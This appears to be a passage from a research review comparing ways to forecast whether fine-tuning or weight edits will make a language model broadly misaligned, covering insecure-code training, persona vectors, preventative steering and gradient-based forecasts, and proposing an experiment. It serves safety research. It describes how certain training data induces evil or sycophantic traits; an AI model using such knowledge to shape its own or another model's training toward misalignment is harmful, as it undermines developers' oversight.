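The slopes rank the four data sets correctly by misalignment, while the openness ratings have a rank correlation with it of only 0.2. But a random ranking of four items would be correct one time in 24, and the slopes come from models that were already trained. Before training, the slope for insecure code was steep, yet full fine-tuning on it caused almost no misalignment. The measure also failed in the 7B model, where the slope was small after training on medical advice, even though that training had misaligned the model.

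### Forecasting fine-tuning from gradients

Nadaf's first-step reading estimates how far the first weight update moves each prompt's misalignment margin. It correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the later changes, but the readings for insecure and educational code correlated at 0.99 with each other. The reading for educational code must therefore correlate at 0.67 or higher with the changes caused by insecure code, so it would forecast them fairly well even though it comes from the wrong data set.

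It mostly identifies the prompts whose margin moves easily, much as the side effects Ong and colleagues reported depended mainly on which behavior was scored. This is of little use to a developer choosing between data sets.

Grant and colleagues used activation gradients to forecast which persona vector would protect a model if added during training. They added each vector and checked whether the gradient then pointed away from the trait. With the evil vector, the gradient pointed away from both evil and sycophancy. With the sycophancy vector, it pointed away from sycophancy, but on evil texts it still pointed slightly toward evil (cosine 0.007 at strength 5). The table gives the trait scores after fine-tuning.

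| Training texts | No vector | Evil vector | Sycophancy vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 91.7 | 44.5 (strength 1.5) | 81.4 (strength 5) |
| Sycophantic | 94.1 | 59.2 (strength 5) | 56.2 (strength 1.5) |

The evil vector protects against sycophancy much better than the sycophancy vector protects against evil. The gradient forecast this asymmetry, which the cosine between the two vectors couldn't have done because it is the same in both directions. Only the two pairs that mix the traits really test the gradient's forecast, though, because adding almost any vector produces a gradient that opposes that vector.

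Hallucination is the main exception. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector shifted the gradient strongly but gave little protection. In Qwen3-4B, the gradient pointed away from hallucination even without the vector, and adding the vector at strength 3 lowered the score only from 99.2 to 98.5. In the same model, the pirate-speech vector reversed the gradient and lowered the score from 95.2 to 2.5, as forecast.

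The size of the gradient shift also doesn't predict which method works better. In Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation prompting shifted the gradient less than preventative steering did, but it reduced the evil score to 0.9, compared with 55.8 for steering.

Forecasts from a model's internals should also be compared with forecasts made by examining the training data. *Alignment Forecasting* uses the training data to predict whether fine-tuning will cause broad misalignment. Filtering the data according to these forecasts often reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in evaluations of the model's behavior. The tests used data sets of 1,000 examples.

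### What a weight edit will do

Methods for forecasting the effect of editing a finished model's weights are much less developed. Sun and colleagues chose the settings for Steer2Edit by trying them and measuring the edited models. Nadaf's three edits show that a direction's success in steering can be a misleading guide to the effect of an edit, but three edits are too few for a correlation. The share of an update that lies in a set of directions is also a poor guide to their effect. In Feng and colleagues' owl student, the directions that carried the preference made up very little of the update.

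A first-order forecast is easy to write down. Take an edit ΔW = λukᵀ to a writer matrix, and let g be the gradient of a behavior score with respect to the matrix's output. For an input a at one token, the score changes by about

λ (g·u)(k·a)

and adding αv to the same output changes it by α(g·v). Both forecasts use the same gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute. The weight edit has the additional factor k·a, so a trial with the steering vector would forecast the wrong sign for any input where k·a is negative, if u = v and both strengths are positive.

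Nadaf's first-step reading is the same kind of calculation, summed over all the weights. But Nadaf compared it with the result of at least 20 training steps, not with the effect of that first step. Calculating it for finished edits such as Steer2Edit's would take little compute and show how large an edit can be before the first-order forecast becomes inaccurate.

### The measurements compared

The table groups the results by the kind of edit. Rows marked "after training" describe measurements that cannot serve as forecasts.

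| Edit | Measurement | Outcome | Sample | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Gap between means (Bas and Novak) | Trait score | 50 behaviors, one model | r = −0.045 |
| Steering | Agreement among differences (Braun) | Change in preferred answer, share of backfires | 36 data sets, one model | Significant rank correlations |
| Steering | Gap divided by spread (Braun) | Same | Same | Significant rank correlations |
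| Steering | Cosine with original vector (Luo and colleagues) | Effect on sycophancy | Random-sign vectors, one model | Rank correlation 0.94 |
| Steering | Cosine between steering vectors (Ong and colleagues) | Side effects | 67 behaviors, three models | At most 23% of variance |
| Steering | Map to later layers plus probe (Ong and colleagues) | Sign of side effects | 67 behaviors, three models | 68–78% correct |
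| Fine-tuning | Projection difference (Chen and colleagues) | Trait score | Fine-tunes of two models | Strong correlation |
| Fine-tuning | Activation shift, after training (Chen and colleagues) | Trait score | Fine-tunes of two models | r = 0.76–0.97 |
| Fine-tuning | Trial steering (Blank and colleagues) | Student's preference | 16 animals | Rank correlation 0.752 |
| Fine-tuning | Steered loss (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues) | Whether data are harmful | Prompts and data sets | Area 0.82 and 0.91 |
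| Fine-tuning | Loss slope, after training (Drake and Eberstadt) | Misaligned answers | Four data sets | Correct order |
| Fine-tuning | First weight step (Nadaf) | Change in margin per prompt | Two kinds of code, one model | r = 0.77–0.80 |
| Fine-tuning with added vector | Gradient cosine (Grant and colleagues) | Protection from a trait | Two vectors, two traits | Correct order, fails for hallucination |
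| Weight edit | None tested across many edits | – | – | – |

The strengths aren't comparable across rows. Nadaf's correlation describes differences between prompts, for example, while Blank and colleagues' describes differences between traits.

### A test of both kinds of forecast

None of these studies compares activation-derived and weight-derived forecasts of the same outcome. Drake and Eberstadt come closest, because they measured both the shift in activations and the weight update along the persona direction in the same models. LoRA on insecure code stood out on both measures, and it was also the only one of the four combinations of method and code to cause clear misalignment. But they took both measurements after training, and with only four models and two measurements that agree, their results can't show which one forecasts misalignment better.

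Fine-tuning on insecure code also suggests where the two kinds of forecast would differ. LoRA and full fine-tuning produced different results, but the projection difference and the steered loss give both the same forecast because they depend only on the original model and the data. A weight-derived forecast can use the actual adapter and optimizer, so it could differ between the two runs. Nobody has tested whether it would predict the difference correctly.

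A direct test would use one instruction-tuned model and about 100 pairs of small data sets. Each pair would contain harmful and harmless answers to the same questions in the same format. Before training, researchers would compute the projection difference, the steered loss and Nadaf's first-step reading. They would then train the model on each data set, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, and measure the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

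The forecast should be of the difference within each pair, because taking the difference removes the changes that any fine-tuning on such questions would cause. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.6 with 80% power takes roughly 100 pairs, and testing more prompts can't make up for having fewer data sets. The persona vector and the misalignment margin should also come from the same example answers. Otherwise, one forecast might be more accurate only because its examples were better.

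The comparison should also include two methods that need less compute. One forecasts from the data alone, as in *Alignment Forecasting*. The other is a short pilot run, which is promising because the pattern of margin changes in Nadaf's runs was already in place after 20 steps. But a two-epoch pilot would have missed the peacock preference, which trial steering forecast correctly. Researchers with enough completed runs could also fit a forecasting model to the results. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) compares its approach to Datamodels, a 2022 method that predicts how a model trained on part of a data set will perform on fixed test examples.

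A similar design would work for finished models. For each of 50 traits, researchers could build a steering vector and a weight edit that writes along it, then scale both to change the model's output on neutral text by the same amount. They would then compare each measurement with the effects of both edits. If agreement among differences forecast the effects of the vectors but not those of the weight edits, the factor k·a would be the first explanation to check.
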